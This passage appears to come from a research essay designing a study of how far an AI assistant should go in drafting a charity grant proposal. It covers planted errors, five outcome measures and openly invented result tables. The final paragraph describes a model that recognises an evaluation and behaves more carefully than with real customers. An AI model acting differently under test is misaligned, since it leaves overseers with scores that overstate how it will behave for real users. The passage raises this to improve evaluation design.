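The assistant's work contains the same four errors in each of the first three groups. It uses an old attendance figure, asks for a cost the foundation doesn't fund, promises staff who aren't on the rota, and gives a total that doesn't add up. The pack contains what people need to spot all four. The first three errors are visible in the plan, but the wrong total appears only in the full text. Unless people correct an error in the plan, it carries over into the proposal. The researchers tell everyone about the errors afterwards.

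They take five measurements:

- **Quality.** Two grants officers score each proposal without knowing which group it came from. They don't see the pack, so most of the planted errors won't also lower the quality score.
- **Time.** The clock runs from opening the pack to submitting the proposal, leaving out the time the assistant spends working.
- **Errors.** The researchers count how many planted errors are missing from the submitted version.
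- **Explanation.** With the proposal and the assistant out of reach, each person answers ten questions that a foundation might ask, such as why the largest cost is necessary.
- **Later performance.** A week later, everyone writes two sections of a proposal for a different charity without AI.

Researchers could also flip a coin to decide whether the assistant proposes the club or the food bank, as in the farm study. The share of people who submit the assistant's proposal at each stopping point would show how much that stopping point encourages them to defer to the assistant.

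### Invented results

The figures in this table are invented. All run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. People without AI take 100 minutes on average, so a group that takes 25 minutes scores 75 for time saved.

| Invented results | Quality | Time saved | Errors removed | Explanation | Later performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 78 | 55 | 50 | 75 | 60 |
| Draft | 80 | 40 | 65 | 65 | 70 |
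| Finished product | 79 | 75 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The three stopping points led to proposals of almost equal quality, so scoring only the proposals would not distinguish between them. If the comparison group scored 65 on the later task, people would have learned something from working on a draft, but the other two stopping points would have left them worse off than practising alone.

The next table combines the invented results using four sets of weights, given as percentages in the order of the columns above.

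| Priorities | Weights | Plan | Draft | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager who needs the money this week | 50, 40, 10, 0, 0 | 66.0 | 62.5 | **72.5** |
| A manager who must defend the proposal to trustees | 20, 20, 20, 40, 0 | **66.6** | 63.0 | 52.8 |
| A charity training a new deputy | 20, 10, 20, 10, 40 | 62.6 | **67.5** | 53.3 |
| Equal weights | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 63.6 | **64.0** | 54.8 |

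Each stopping point ranks first for some people. Even equal weights aren't neutral, because they make a minute saved worth one percentage point on the explanation questions.

This study compares fixed stopping points. To test whether an assistant chooses well between them, researchers would need a mix of tasks, some with a stated purpose such as training a deputy. They would also need another group in which the assistant decides where to stop. Its choices should produce better results than always planning, always drafting or always finishing. They should also beat a shuffled version, in which the assistant stops at each point as often as before but on randomly chosen tasks. If shuffling makes no difference, the assistant isn't matching its stopping point to the task.

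### Who should set the weights

Few people can say whether explanation deserves a weight of 20% or 40%, but they can answer questions about trade-offs. Under the weights of the manager who faces the trustees, being able to answer one more of the ten questions is worth 20 extra minutes. For the manager in a hurry, removing one more error is worth only about six minutes. Either manager might want to change the weights after seeing these trade-offs.

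The manager should decide what an hour of their own time is worth and whether they want to get better at writing proposals. They have a weaker claim to decide how much errors matter, because errors can also harm the trustees and the families. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue that designers should involve such indirectly affected people early, and that the best course depends on whom one asks and how one defines harm and benefit.

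One way to protect them is to set a minimum for errors removed that speed can't make up for. If the trustees require people to remove at least 60% of the planted errors on average, only the draft qualifies in the invented results, however rushed the manager is.

Developers shouldn't set the weights alone, because they could pick ones that favour their own product. Asking users wouldn't produce a single answer. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* concluded that its respondents may hold fundamentally different views of what collaboration with an agent is. Researchers should therefore publish the five results separately, and register any weights of their own before they see the data.

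### Practical limits

The study would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 175 people in each. If a fifth of participants don't return after a week, researchers would need to recruit 220 per group, or 880 across four groups. Paying participants £25 an hour for a two-hour session and a one-hour follow-up would cost about £62,000. Two graders, each spending 15 minutes on every document at £40 an hour, would add about £32,000.

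Chen and colleagues offer a way to get more precise estimates from a small number of measurements. Only about 5% of their users' sessions received a rating, so they trained a model to predict the missing ratings and used the rated sessions to correct its errors. This narrowed the range of uncertainty by about 40%, which would otherwise take nearly three times as many ratings. The method could also work for quiz scores. Suppose people who take a quiz on their work average 60%, and the model predicts 62% for them and 64% for everyone else. The estimate for the whole group then rises from 60% to as much as 62%. The method requires the people who take the quiz to resemble those who don't, so researchers should choose them at random instead of asking for volunteers. Quiz scores may also be harder to predict than satisfaction.

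A week is long enough to show what people learned from one proposal, but deskilling may not appear until they have delegated proposals for a year. Over a year, people also change jobs, try other assistants and drop out of the study. If the people who have come to depend most on the assistant are also the most likely to avoid a test without it, the results will understate deskilling.

By then, developers will have replaced the model, but researchers can keep using prepared plans, drafts and proposals to study how people check work of a known quality. They could then repeat a smaller version of the study with each new model's own output. As models improve, however, prepared work with four errors in six pages may become unrealistic. Someone who has received fifty faultless proposals probably reads the next one less carefully than a participant who has just started using the assistant.

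Prepared materials don't help test where an assistant itself chooses to stop. A model that recognises a test may ask more careful questions than it would for a customer, and many benchmark requests are easy to recognise. For example, some in HumanAgencyBench come from users who care more about palindromes than about money. Developers can check whether the test changes the assistant's behaviour by comparing how often it stops to ask in the test and in ordinary use, for similar requests. If it asks about the club's funding in nine out of ten tests but only two out of ten real conversations, its test score overstates how often it will ask when the charity uses it.
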